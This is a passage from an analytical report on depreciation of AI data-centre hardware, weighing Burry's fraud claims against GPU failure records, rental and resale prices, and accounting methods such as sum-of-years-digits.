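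Burry cites a podcast remark by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who said he "didn't want to get stuck with massive scale of one generation" of chips because later generations would need very different power and cooling. Burry took this as a sign that Microsoft's accounting lives are unrealistically long. MBI Deep Dives reads it as ordinary caution about buying too much at once, which seems the better reading for chips. The remark raises more doubt about the lives of buildings, which Microsoft depreciates over 15 years or more. If a hall's power and cooling suit only one or two generations of chips, part of that hall may become obsolete nearly as fast as the chips do.

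Nvidia replied to Burry in a memo to Wall Street analysts, which Reuters' *Nvidia rebuts critics in memo to analysts amid pushback campaign* (2025) described as a point-by-point rebuttal. On useful lives, according to The American Bazaar, Nvidia said that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because that is how long they last and stay in use. It added that its A100 chips, released in 2020, still run at high utilization. Janus Henderson, an asset manager, reports that Nvidia's finance chief also told investors that six-year-old chips of this generation were fully used. (In November 2025 none of them was quite that old.)

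Burry stood by his analysis and called Nvidia's memo "one straw man after another", according to Briefly's *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry says Nvidia's memo was 'disappointing'*. He complained that Nvidia had defended the depreciation of its own equipment, which he had never questioned. The memo's point that customers depreciate their chips over four to six years is also a weak rebuttal, because that is the practice Burry objects to. High utilization is better evidence, but a chip can be busy all day at a rent that barely covers its electricity. Rajgopal, an accounting professor, argues more generally that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough.

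(Nearly everyone in this argument has money on it. Burry has bet against Nvidia, Nvidia sells the chips, Morrow owns no technology shares, and MBI Deep Dives is the newsletter of an investor who describes himself as on the other side of Burry's bet.)

*What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports three arguments that the research firm Alpine Macro made for long useful lives. First, its analysts said that new software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, although this does not bring it closer to newer chips if the same software speeds them up as well. Second, they expected demand to shift towards inference, the work of running a finished AI model for its users, where a larger number of old chips can replace a few new ones. They noted that Google still runs seven- to eight-year-old AI chips of its own design at full utilization, which is longer than the six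 years Alphabet assumes in its accounts. Third, they expected Chinese demand to sustain a black market in chips. That supports prices in general, but auditors should not let a US company rely on illegal sales when it estimates residual values.

MBI Deep Dives, whose author worried about depreciation in early 2025 but later changed his mind, describes a similar "value cascade". New chips train the most advanced models, the chips they replace run those models for customers, and the oldest chips do bulk work. His example is YouTube, which might use old GPUs overnight to compute a numerical summary of each new video for search and recommendations. It doesn't matter if the job finishes forty minutes late, and an old GPU still does it more cheaply than an ordinary processor. Rajgopal reports that Nadella reached the same conclusion in November 2026, when he told a New York conference that software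 can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. In April 2026 Fortune reported that a critic named Brightman thinks AI hardware loses its value in about three years. He considers an asset obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its yearly depreciation and the cost of the capital tied up in it. For example, a $120 server might bring in, after running costs, $60 in its first year, then $45, $30, $18, $10 and $5. With depreciation of $20 a year over six years and a 10% annual capital charge on its book value, it passes his test for three years. In the fourth it brings in $18, short of the $26 required, so by his test it is obsolete.

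The server's owner would keep it running for all six years, because the $120 is already spent and the machine still brings in more than it costs to run. Accounting rules define useful life as the period of expected use, so they also give six years. Six years and three years are both correct for this machine, under different tests. The server was also a good purchase, since it returned $168, worth about $136 at the time of purchase when discounted at 10%.

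But this server earned 80% of its cash in the first three years, while straight-line depreciation charged only half its cost. If the company had spread the $120 in proportion to the cash, it would have charged about $96 by the end of year three instead of $60. That closes about 60% of the gap between the charges under a six-year and a three-year life, even though nobody misjudged how long the server would run. MBI Deep Dives agrees with Burry that straight-line depreciation makes near-term profit look higher when the benefits come early, and no finance chief is volunteering to switch. The rules require only a "systematic and rational" way of spreading the cost, and both patterns qualify. I think the criticism is most convincing as a complaint about the method, though "fraud" is then the wrong word.

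### One life for the whole server

Cooper agrees with the critics that early depreciation on AI equipment may well be too low, but he blames the US rules, which all five hyperscalers follow. Those rules allow a company to depreciate the parts of a server separately but don't require it, while the international standard, IAS 16, does.

Even a careful company can misstate depreciation by applying a single useful life to a whole server. The server with $80 of four-year chips and $40 of eight-year parts should incur $25 of depreciation a year at first, but a blended life of six years gives only $20. Weighting the average by cost gives a life of 5.3 years and a charge of $22.50, which is still too low. A life of 4.8 years gives the correct $25. It is shorter than either average because the short-lived parts have a disproportionate effect on the yearly charge. Averaging good-faith estimates of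 useful lives therefore understates depreciation in the early years, and the error grows with the chips' share of the cost.

If the chips are depreciated over six years but last only four, a third of their cost, about $27, is still on the books when they give out and becomes an expense at once. If the chips had their own four-year schedule, nothing would be left to write off.

Depreciating a server's parts separately can also weaken the critics' case. Annual depreciation on a $120 server is $20 over six years and $40 over three. If only the chips have a three-year life and the rest keeps six, the annual charge is $33, which reduces the shortfall from $20 to $13. Burry's chart covered servers and network equipment as a whole, while his argument about obsolescence is about AI chips. If his total applies a chip's life to racks, cables and ordinary servers, it is too high, but outsiders can't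 tell whether it does without a published breakdown by type of equipment.

### What made Waste Management's estimates a fraud

A wrong estimate, even one wrong by billions, is not in itself fraud under US securities law. The SEC has to show that managers knowingly or recklessly misled investors about something important. Burry is right that the companies lengthened the useful lives of their servers and that their profits rose. It is arguable that those lives are too long for chips, and whether anyone at the companies knew they were too long is an open question.

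Parker regards the split between Amazon and Meta in January 2025 as the most telling fact in the debate, because the companies revised the useful lives of similar fleets in opposite directions in the same quarter. He attributes the difference in profit to "the elasticity of the estimate" but doesn't say which company was right. Behind the Balance Sheet, a newsletter on company accounts, asked why adding half a year was worth $2.9 billion to Meta when cutting a full year cost Amazon only about $1 billion, and suspected that the figures were inconsistent. Amazon changed the useful life of only part of its fleet, which explains most of the difference. The opposite revisions show that the estimate leaves room for judgment, but not that either company disbelieved its own.

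The obvious comparison is Waste Management, the refuse company whose restatement was the largest of its time, because it also extended useful lives repeatedly. The SEC's *Complaint* against six of its officers describes in unusual detail how it did this. The company's North American divisions depreciated each garbage truck over eight years and assumed no salvage value. Headquarters then adjusted the totals as if the trucks lasted twelve years and had a salvage value of $30,000 each. For a $150,000 truck, for example, this would cut the yearly charge from $18,750 to $10,000. Headquarters hid the adjustments from the divisions.

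The SEC alleged that managers made unsupported changes to useful lives or salvage values every year from 1988 to 1996. The changes lowered net depreciation each year. Managers made most of them in the fourth quarter and applied them back to the start of the year, which the rules forbid. They never told investors, although the rules required it. Adjustments made at headquarters, including those to depreciation, brought profit to the internal budget or within the range of public forecasts in 14 of 21 quarters.

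In May 1992 the auditor, Arthur Andersen, pointed out that the company had found a new way to raise salvage values or lives in the fourth quarter of each of the past five years, and recommended a thorough one-time study. Management refused. In March 1994, six months after the company had doubled the trucks' salvage value, James Koenig, the finance chief, told a purchasing agent to write a memo supporting the $30,000. The agent wrote a page and a half with no data. The controller of the North American business began a proper study in November 1995. When its results contradicted the salvage values the following January, Koenig stopped the study and ordered every copy of its memorandum destroyed, including the file on the author's computer.

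Four of the officers settled without admitting anything, but Koenig went to trial. A jury found his accounting strategies fraudulent, and the trial judge fined him about $2.1 million and ordered him to give up three years' bonuses (Easterbrook, 2009, the appeal court's opinion in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Koenig*). With interest he had to pay more than $4 million, according to the SEC's *James E. Koenig*, and he is permanently barred from being an officer or director of a public company.

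The evidence about what managers knew mattered much more than how long a garbage truck really lasts. They used two different lives for the same truck inside one company, suppressed a study because of its answer, and timed changes to hit a target while hiding them from investors. Depreciation was only one of several devices. *SEC v. James Koenig* gives the example of a $50 million landfill with a 20-year life that closes after ten. The remaining $25 million should be recorded as a loss at once, but Koenig moved such amounts onto other landfills that were still open.

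The hyperscalers, by contrast, announced their longer lives, usually in advance, and published the effect on profit. Amazon also shortened some of its lives, which reduced its earnings, and took a $920 million charge on equipment it retired early, whereas Koenig would have spread that amount over the rest of the fleet. The cases are similar in that lives were lengthened repeatedly (three times in five years for Amazon's servers) and the studies behind the changes are private.

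Burry's claim of fraud would be stronger if a company's data-centre planners expected to replace its GPUs after three or four years while its accounts assumed six, or if its finance team had ignored an engineering study. No such evidence is public. The only internal documents to reach the press, Meta's memos on keeping ordinary servers for seven years, point towards longer use, though they don't cover AI servers. On the evidence so far, Burry may have a good argument that depreciation expense is understated but a poor one that companies committed fraud.

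### Regulators and auditors

By early December 2026 the SEC had brought no case over the useful lives of AI servers, but its inquiries are confidential at first, so this means little on its own. Auditors had approved the accounts of both Amazon and Meta, whose estimates moved in opposite directions. AS 2501, the US auditing standard for estimates that Parker cites, requires auditors to gather enough evidence that an estimate is reasonable and to examine the data and assumptions behind it. Their approval is some reassurance, but Arthur Andersen gave Waste Management clean audit reports despite knowing about its practices.

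The SEC and auditors have focused on who should record a data centre and its debts, rather than on how long its servers last. In May 2026 Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said that her staff was getting many accounting questions about the financing of AI data centres, and she called for clear disclosure (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing*, 2026). Meta's auditor designated a data centre financing deal a critical audit matter, meaning that it required especially difficult judgment. Oracle's auditor did not do so for Oracle's deal, according to Usvyatsky, an accounting researcher.

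In November 2026 several newspapers reported that the SEC was investigating Nvidia's accounting. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* reports that the inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges, and Tangermann (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*, notes that the issues are unclear. Nvidia sells the chips, while the dispute over useful lives is about how buyers depreciate them, so there is no reason yet to connect the investigation to that dispute.

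The only formal request on the subject has come from a private citizen, Raymond Gillis of Melrose, Massachusetts, who asked the SEC in July 2026 to write a new disclosure rule. In *Petition for Rulemaking Pursuant to SEC Rule 192*, Gillis (2026) asks that companies with large AI investments publish the age of their computing equipment by year of purchase, how heavily they use it, what they have retired or written down, and how much a different useful life would change their depreciation. Anyone may file such a petition, and the SEC doesn't have to adopt the rule. With those figures, outsiders could apply the arithmetic in the table above to a company's real purchases.

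## Failure and retirement records: how long the hardware runs

The hyperscalers don't publish the retirement figures that Gillis asked for, so the evidence on how long GPUs last comes mostly from research computing centres and engineering papers about AI training. This evidence matters to the accounting dispute because a GPU that breaks after three years can't have a six-year useful life. But most of these records cover errors or stoppages, and only those for Delta and Titan cover replacements.

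| System | GPUs | Period | Events counted | Replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 training | 16,384 H100 | 54 days | 419 unexpected interruptions | Not given |
| Meta, later training job | About 32,000 | Not given | 678 interruptions | Not given |
| Delta, Illinois | 448 A100 | 895 days | 14,821 critical errors | 4 |
| Delta, Illinois | 608 H100 | 146 days | 1,821 critical errors | 2 |
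| Titan, Oak Ridge | 18,688 K20 | 2012 to 2019 | 4,220 first failures | About 8,500 by early 2017 |
| Summit, Oak Ridge | Over 27,000 V100 | 2018 to 2024 | None | Not given |

### Interruptions are not replacements

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 language model stopped unexpectedly 419 times over 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed 268 of the stops to GPUs. (The paper gives the GPU share as 58.7%, but its counts add up to 64%.) Most of the rest came from software bugs, network equipment and unplanned maintenance.

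These counts are good enough for estimating how often a large job will stop, but not how often GPUs fail permanently. The job used 21.2 million GPU-hours in those 54 days, so it stopped once per 50,700 GPU-hours. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* gives almost the same figure, 50,000 hours, as the time it takes a single H100 to fail. If each stop meant that a GPU had failed permanently, 17% of the GPUs would fail every year. Counting only the stops that Meta blamed on GPUs would give 11% a year, or more than a quarter of the fleet in three years.

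Neither percentage measures how fast GPUs wear out, because all the GPUs in such a job work in step and a brief fault in one can stop the other 16,383. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days, and automated systems handled the rest. That count doesn't measure replacements either, because software can set a bad GPU aside for a technician to inspect later.

A single bad machine can also stop a job repeatedly. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a later Meta job in which seven servers caused all 37 interruptions from numerical errors. Faults in the servers' operating system usually cleared after a reboot. In the paper, replacing a GPU means bringing in a standby so that training can continue, whatever happens to the original. Faulty GPU processors were once the top cause of interruptions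 in Meta's job, but their share fell to 7.4% after engineers fixed specific problems and isolated malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. Because engineers can reduce interruptions in this way, the interruption rate is a poor guide to how long a GPU lasts.

The share of failures that need new hardware is hard to estimate. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites one study in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, and another, of 256 GPUs, in which it fixed 73%. The other 77% at ByteDance is an upper limit on replacements, since some of those machines may have needed just a reset or a repair.

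*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's report of hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. That would be 24% to 60% a year. If IBM was counting servers, and each server had eight GPUs with one of them behind each failure, the rate per GPU would be 3% to 7.5% a year. These rates also count servers that return to service after repair.

### GPUs replaced at Delta

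The Delta cluster at the University of Illinois has the most useful record for modern chips, because it covers both errors and replacements for the same GPUs. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports 14,821 critical errors on 448 Nvidia A100s between October 2022 and March 2025. In that period the operators replaced four of the GPUs, each because it wouldn't start.

The A100s averaged 13.5 critical errors per GPU per year, but few of these errors led to a replacement. The operators replaced about 0.4% of the GPUs a year, which would come to about 2% over six years. About 60% of the errors were memory-addressing errors, which a bug in a user's own program can cause.

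Suppose a server costs $120, including $80 for chips, and the owner pays the original price for replacements. Depreciation over a six-year life is $20 a year. Replacing failed chips would add about $9 a year at an 11% annual failure rate, or 30 cents at Delta's rate.

Delta's GPUs probably fail less often than those in a commercial AI data centre. Cui and colleagues began counting after a testing period in which errors were about ten times as frequent and the operators had already replaced hardware. Liquid cooling kept the A100s at an average of 40°C, and they were busy only 51% of the time. The H100s had two replacements in 146 days, or about 0.8% a year, but two is too few to show that they are less durable than the A100s.

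*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that the operator of France's Jean Zay supercomputer keeps GPUs in intensive use for five to six years, running 85% to 94% of the time, and then moves them to lighter work for several more. To estimate the carbon emissions from making the machines, the paper assumes six years of heavy use and four of lighter use. The paper describes normal practice and gives no count of GPU failures. Jean Zay's H100s arrived only in 2024, so nobody knows yet whether they will last as long.

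### Titan's faulty boards

By early 2017, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had replaced roughly 8,500 of the 18,688 GPUs in its Titan supercomputer, or 45%, according to Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*. The laboratory replaced GPUs pre-emptively because so many others were failing. Nvidia no longer made the part, so the laboratory couldn't replace them all and chose those most likely to fail according to Nvidia's analysis.

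Most GPU failures in the Titan supercomputer were either a memory error too large for the chip to correct or a loss of contact with the rest of the server. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) describes both as signs of failing resistors on the circuit boards. In the cleaned data that *SSH-Net* (2026) uses, 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs (22%) had one of these failures, and the rest left service without either.

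Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, analysed more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation and found that reliability depended strongly on how well the cooling removed heat. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads their survival curves as showing that over 95% of the GPUs at the bottom of the cabinets, the coolest part, survived three years. At six years the figure was above 90% in the best positions and a little over 60% in the worst.

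These survival rates can be consistent with 8,500 replacements because a survival analysis normally treats a GPU removed while it still works as having an unknown lifetime, not as a failure. This overstates the hardware's reliability if the removed GPUs were the most likely to fail, as they were on Titan. Goedecke says the study tried to account for this, but he didn't check how.

Oak Ridge ran Titan for nearly seven years and shut it down on 1 August 2019 (HPCwire, *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer*, 2019). Goedecke thinks Titan could have kept running, but that newer hardware was a better use of the money. Its successor, Summit, ran for six years on more than 27,000 V100 GPUs. He found no sign that the laboratory had to buy a second set of GPUs. This is some evidence that they last longer than three years, though a count of replacements would be stronger evidence.

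### Where "one to three years" comes from

A widely repeated claim is that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years. Goedecke traces it to a Twitter post from around October 2024 by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor. The post quotes an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google, who said of GPUs in constant heavy use, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most". Tom's Hardware spread the claim more widely in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, which gave a life of one to two years, and three at most, for GPUs busy 60% to 70% of the time. Tom's Hardware said it could not verify the speaker's name.

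The quotation probably came from a paid interview. Goedecke noticed that similar screenshots on the same account credited Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions. He argues that paying insiders rewards them for sounding confident, and that an architect who knew Google's real failure rate would have given it. I find this persuasive, though it is a guess about an anonymous person's motives. The quotation is also worded as an estimate ("I think") and came with no data.

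The claim also fits the records poorly. If GPUs failed at a steady rate between one and three years of age, about 325 of Delta's 448 A100s would have failed during the 895-day study, but the operators replaced four. Delta's GPUs ran under easier conditions than most AI chips, but that is unlikely to explain an eighty-fold difference. This doesn't refute Burry's estimate of two to three years, which is based on obsolescence.

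A better-founded reason to associate GPUs with three years is that data centres typically retire them at about that age, in line with the warranty period, according to Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026). They built a computer from second-hand parts, buying V100s in 2024, six years after that model's launch, and running 128 of them for a year. The cluster's success shows that owners can retire GPUs well before the hardware fails. It doesn't show how many V100s had already failed, because the team stress-tested the chips beforehand, rejected the unsuitable ones and added 10% more as spares.

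### Retirement by cloud companies

According to Goedecke, the chief executive of AWS said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia released the A100 in May 2020, so none was six years old at the time, and the statement doesn't show that they will last that long. A server can also stay in service after its owner has replaced some of its GPUs, and Goedecke wonders whether AWS had a stock of unused A100s to swap in. If the statement is accurate, the equipment that Amazon retired early at the end of 2024, at a cost of $920 million, included no A100 servers.

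Goedecke also cites Google's claim that its eight-year-old AI chips, called TPUs, run at "100% utilization", as do Alpine Macro's analysts. The claim could be true even if Google had scrapped nine-tenths of the original chips, and neither Goedecke nor the analysts say how many are left.

Trail of Bits, a security company, reported in *What would you do with that old GPU?* (2024) that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure had dropped ten-year-old server GPUs, while AWS had not. It described these GPUs as still installed and working, but useless for machine learning compared with their much faster successors. The hardware may therefore still work when a cloud company stops renting it out.

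### Newer chips and full data centres

None of these records covers several years of Nvidia's newest systems, which pack dozens of GPUs into one rack. Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* warns that training a large model for months pushes hardware beyond what conventional data-centre equipment was designed for. In rack-scale systems such as the GB200 NVL72, a problem can affect several connected units at once.

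At Delta, each H100 had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as each A100. An H100 has 2.4 times as much memory but the same limit of 512 spare rows to replace faulty ones. A faulty H100 row had no spare to replace it eight times in 146 days, which never happened with the A100s in 895 days. Both H100s that the operators replaced had this problem. Memory also caused 23% of the interruptions in Meta's later job, more than any other cause. If memory keeps growing faster than the supply of spare rows, newer GPUs may wear out sooner than the A100 record suggests.

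By Goedecke's figures, Nvidia's B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times the work, so a data centre that has used up its power supply could do 2.5 times as much with the same electricity by replacing its working A100s. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) describes a case in which electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for the chip's output. The chip is then worth almost nothing, whatever its book value. Cao and colleagues' V100s came close to that point, because they use so much more energy for the same work that the cluster makes financial sense only where electricity is cheap.

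## Rental and resale prices: how fast the hardware loses earning power

Most AI chips seem to keep working for more than three years, so the critics' case depends on how much an old chip can still earn. Rental prices are good evidence of this, and prices for used chips are thinner evidence.

### What an H100 rents for

The best record of rental prices covers Nvidia's H100 and comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. SemiAnalysis publishes two useful series in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, both in dollars per GPU per hour. The composite index averages prices across the cloud market, with extra weight on the hyperscalers. The contract series gives the middle half of prices for one-year rentals, from a monthly survey of companies that rent GPUs or rent them out.

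| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
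| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 |

The midpoint price of a one-year GPU rental fell 44%, from $3.05 an hour in the first half of 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then climbed back to $2.40 by April 2026, about a fifth below its starting level. Critics usually quote a steeper fall, from about $8 an hour at the height of the shortage to under $3 by late 2025, but few chips earned $8 for long. Most rentals run for six months or more, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and the one-year price was never much above $3.

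Few people expected the rebound. The usual forecast in 2025 was that H100 rents would fall as Nvidia delivered Blackwell, its next generation of chips, which provides computing at a much lower cost. SemiAnalysis gives several reasons why rents rose instead. Demand jumped as people began to use AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, and as image and video generation spread. Memory chip prices also soared, making new AI servers so expensive that some operators delayed installing them. And AI companies renewed their H100 rentals, so few of these chips came back onto the market. SemiAnalysis arranges GPU rentals itself and was more bullish than most, but it checks its survey against actual transactions.

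The composite barely moved while contract prices rose by 38%. Providers of short-term rentals usually change their prices rarely, so a shortage first appears as a lack of available chips. By February 2026, on-demand H100s had sold out at a price that looked unchanged.

Rental price indexes for the rest of 2026 differ. The Korean news article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) quotes the trading platform Ornn's H100 price of $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an index of completed rentals from specialist GPU rental companies stood at $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. In November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. About $2.75 an hour is a fair estimate for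 short rentals that autumn, but it is unclear whether rents will rise or fall.

### What an older chip earns, sells for and costs to match

The A100, released in 2020, rented for $4.10 an hour on Amazon's cloud at launch and now rents for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year, according to Zeoli (2026) in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, a newsletter analysis for investors. Keeping one running costs about 40 cents an hour in cash, mostly for data centre space, with only 5 cents for electricity. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a study by a Chinese medical AI company, puts electricity and maintenance for the A800, a close relative of the A100, at 14 cents an hour, excluding space and the rest of the server. It puts the chip's purchase cost at another 64 cents an hour, spread over three years of constant use.

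A six-year-old A100 earns between two and a half and four times its cash cost. *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026) reported that CoreWeave had signed A100 contracts running into 2029. The A100 design will be nine years old by then, though the machines themselves may be younger.

Resale prices have fallen faster than rents. Nvidia sold the V100 for $10,000 in 2018. Cao and colleagues bought a batch for about $215 each in May 2024, and by March 2026 the price had dropped to about $60. The 40-gigabyte A100 fell from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900. Used H100s were selling for $18,500 in March 2026, compared with a list price of about $32,000 in 2024.

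These prices are roughly in line with a six-year schedule for the older chips. A V100 bought at launch would have reached a book value of zero in May 2024, when it sold for 2% of its original price. An A100 bought at launch would have had a book value of $333 in March 2026, well below its price on the used market. The H100's price is less favorable to the hyperscalers. It fell 42% from list in about two years, and if it kept falling in a straight line it would reach zero in a little under five years. A six-year straight-line schedule writes off half a chip's cost in three years, so a critic of that schedule has to show a faster loss than that. At its current pace, the H100 would lose more than half its value in that time.

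Cao and colleagues also fitted a curve to the prices and concluded that GPUs lose value faster as they age. The curve is a poor forecasting tool. They had no data for the first three or four years after a chip's release, and the curve gives a V100 price of about $715 for May 2024, more than three times what the team paid. Extended by one year, it gives an A100 price below $300 in March 2027. An A100 rented 70% of the time at $1.02 an hour would earn more than ten times that in the same year, after cash costs.

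The H100's resale price is also low compared with what it earns in rent. At $2.35 an hour, less 40 cents in cash costs, an H100 rented 70% of the time earns about $12,000 a year, so it would repay its used price in about eighteen months. But the used price covers only the GPU, while the rent also pays for the server and network around it. A buyer also needs a building with electricity, a customer and a willingness to own a chip that may have no warranty. Rajgopal distinguishes "value in use", what the chip will earn inside its owner's business, from "exit value", what a buyer would pay, and warns that exit value can be far below value in use for specialized equipment.

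He adds "replacement value", the cost today of buying the same amount of useful work. It is the hardest of these to measure, and two estimates for the H100 differ widely. Cao and colleagues measured how fast different chips run a large language model per dollar of purchase price. By their figures, it would cost about $40,000 to match one used H100 with new B200s, Blackwell chips that cost about $75,000 each in a complete system. (Some of the $40,000 pays for the server around the B200.) But SemiAnalysis writes that, on the most demanding work, Blackwells now generate 30 times more tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model produces, than Hopper chips such as the H100 did a year earlier. At that ratio, matching the H100 would cost $2,500. Some of the improvement comes from software, which may speed up H100s as well.

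Customers who could choose between a B200 and an H100 did not pay thirty times as much to rent the B200. In September 2026, Ornn's prices put a B200 at $6.75 an hour, about twice as much as an H100. SemiAnalysis' composite shows a smaller gap, with the B200 at $3.68 and the H100 at $2.82.

Value in use matters most for setting a useful life in the accounts, because that life depends on how long the owner expects to use the chip. On that measure the A100 has already reached six years. Exit value is a useful outside check for a company that might sell its chips, and it suggests a life closer to five years for H100s. Meta doesn't sell its chips, so a low used price is only a warning to recheck its estimate. Replacement value measures the pressure from rivals with newer chips. It can fall by 90% in a year without shortening how long the owner uses the old chip, as long as customers still pay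 for its output.

### Two tests of economic life

The imaginary $120 server was worth running for six years but met Brightman's stricter test for only three. Market rents let us apply both tests to real chips. An A100 easily passes the first test because it rents for more than it costs to run. If rents keep falling by 18% a year, even the cheapest A100 will cover a running cost of 40 cents an hour until about 2031, eleven years after the chip's release. This test is too generous where electricity is scarce and a better chip could use it.

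The full-cost test adds depreciation and the cost of capital. *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (Brightman, 2026), a report for the investment firm Research Affiliates, applies it to the H100. Brightman assumes that an owner rents out the chip 60% of the time, depreciates it over five years and needs an 8% annual return on its book value. Tully (2026) reports two of the results in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*. The chip makes $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%, but loses more than $4,400 in its fourth, a return of minus 34%. Brightman therefore gives it a three-year life.

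The result depends heavily on the rents. The published returns imply a purchase price of about $32,500. At that price, a $36,000 profit in year two would need a rent of more than $8.50 an hour, but SemiAnalysis' composite fell from $5.78 to $3.91 during 2024. The $4,400 loss in year four implies a rent only about 60 cents above running costs. Brightman bases that rent on an open spot market price of less than $1 in early 2026, though his notes list other indexes at $2 to $3 in December 2025. At the March 2026 one-year contract price of $2.35 and running costs of 40 cents, the loss becomes a profit of about $2,700.

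Brightman's rents are too high at the start and too low at the end, and both errors make the chip's decline look steeper. The test of whether a chip is still productive is reasonable, but its result seems to depend as much on the state of the rental market as on the age of the hardware. For example, an H100 that cost $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and is depreciated over six years and rented 70% of the time needs about $1.84 an hour in its third year to cover running costs, depreciation and an 8% return. The one-year price was $1.70 in October 2025, so the chip failed the test. By March 2026 the price was 50 cents above the required rate, so the chip passed.

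Another problem with using the test to check a company's depreciation is that it takes depreciation from the company's accounts. Under Brightman's five-year schedule, book value is zero after year five, so from year six the chip has to cover only its running costs. An H100 renting for 95 cents would fail in years four and five and then pass in year six, though no sensible owner would switch it off for two years and then turn it back on.

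Brightman's larger concern is that companies must buy new chips to stay competitive once the old ones stop earning good returns. If three years is right, he calculates, only about $215 billion of the $650 billion that the largest companies plan to spend in 2026 adds to their stock of equipment, and the rest replaces hardware that has lost its earning power. This claim is about cash and competition, and it could be true even if every chip stays in service for the full six years.

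A short life also matters less if the hardware pays for itself quickly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) examine a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs that costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building. Major clouds charge $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for such a rack, which costs about $0.2 million a year to run. The economists estimate that the rack would pay for itself in about a year if customers rented it constantly, but they still expect frequent replacement to reduce the cash left over for investors.

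Those are list prices, and the largest customers pay much less. *Adding It Up*, a newsletter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), compares contracts by yearly revenue per megawatt of electrical capacity. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million, while five-year contracts at other companies bring in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. At roughly 150 kilowatts a rack, a five-year customer would pay about $1.5 million to $2.8 million a year, and the payback time lengthens to between 1.7 and 3.6 years. Building the capacity costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year per megawatt when spread over five years. The owner with the cheapest of these contracts may therefore make almost nothing until it expires, so its profit depends on what the chips earn from year six onwards.

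### Matching the charge to the cash

Zeoli thinks a six-year useful life is about right but objects to straight-line depreciation. His example is an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. It is rented 70% of the time (6,132 hours a year) at each year's spot prices and costs 40 cents an hour to run. For the last three years, he assumes a rent of $2.35 an hour.

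The front-loaded method he prefers is called sum-of-years-digits. For a six-year life, the accountant adds the numbers from one to six to get 21, then charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21 in the sixth. The total charged is $40,000 under either method.

| Year | Cash earned | Straight-line charge | Profit | Sum-of-years-digits charge | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
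| 1 | $32,500 | $6,667 | $25,800 | $11,429 | $21,100 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $6,667 | $11,100 | $9,524 | $8,300 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,667 | $8,000 | $7,619 | $7,100 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $6,667 | $5,300 | $5,714 | $6,300 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $6,667 | $5,300 | $3,810 | $8,200 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $6,667 | $5,300 | $1,905 | $10,100 |

Half of the $101,000 comes in during the first two years. Straight-line depreciation equals 21% of that year's cash in year one and 56% in year six, so annual profit falls by four-fifths even though the chip does the same work. An investor who looked only at year one would greatly overestimate how profitable the business is.

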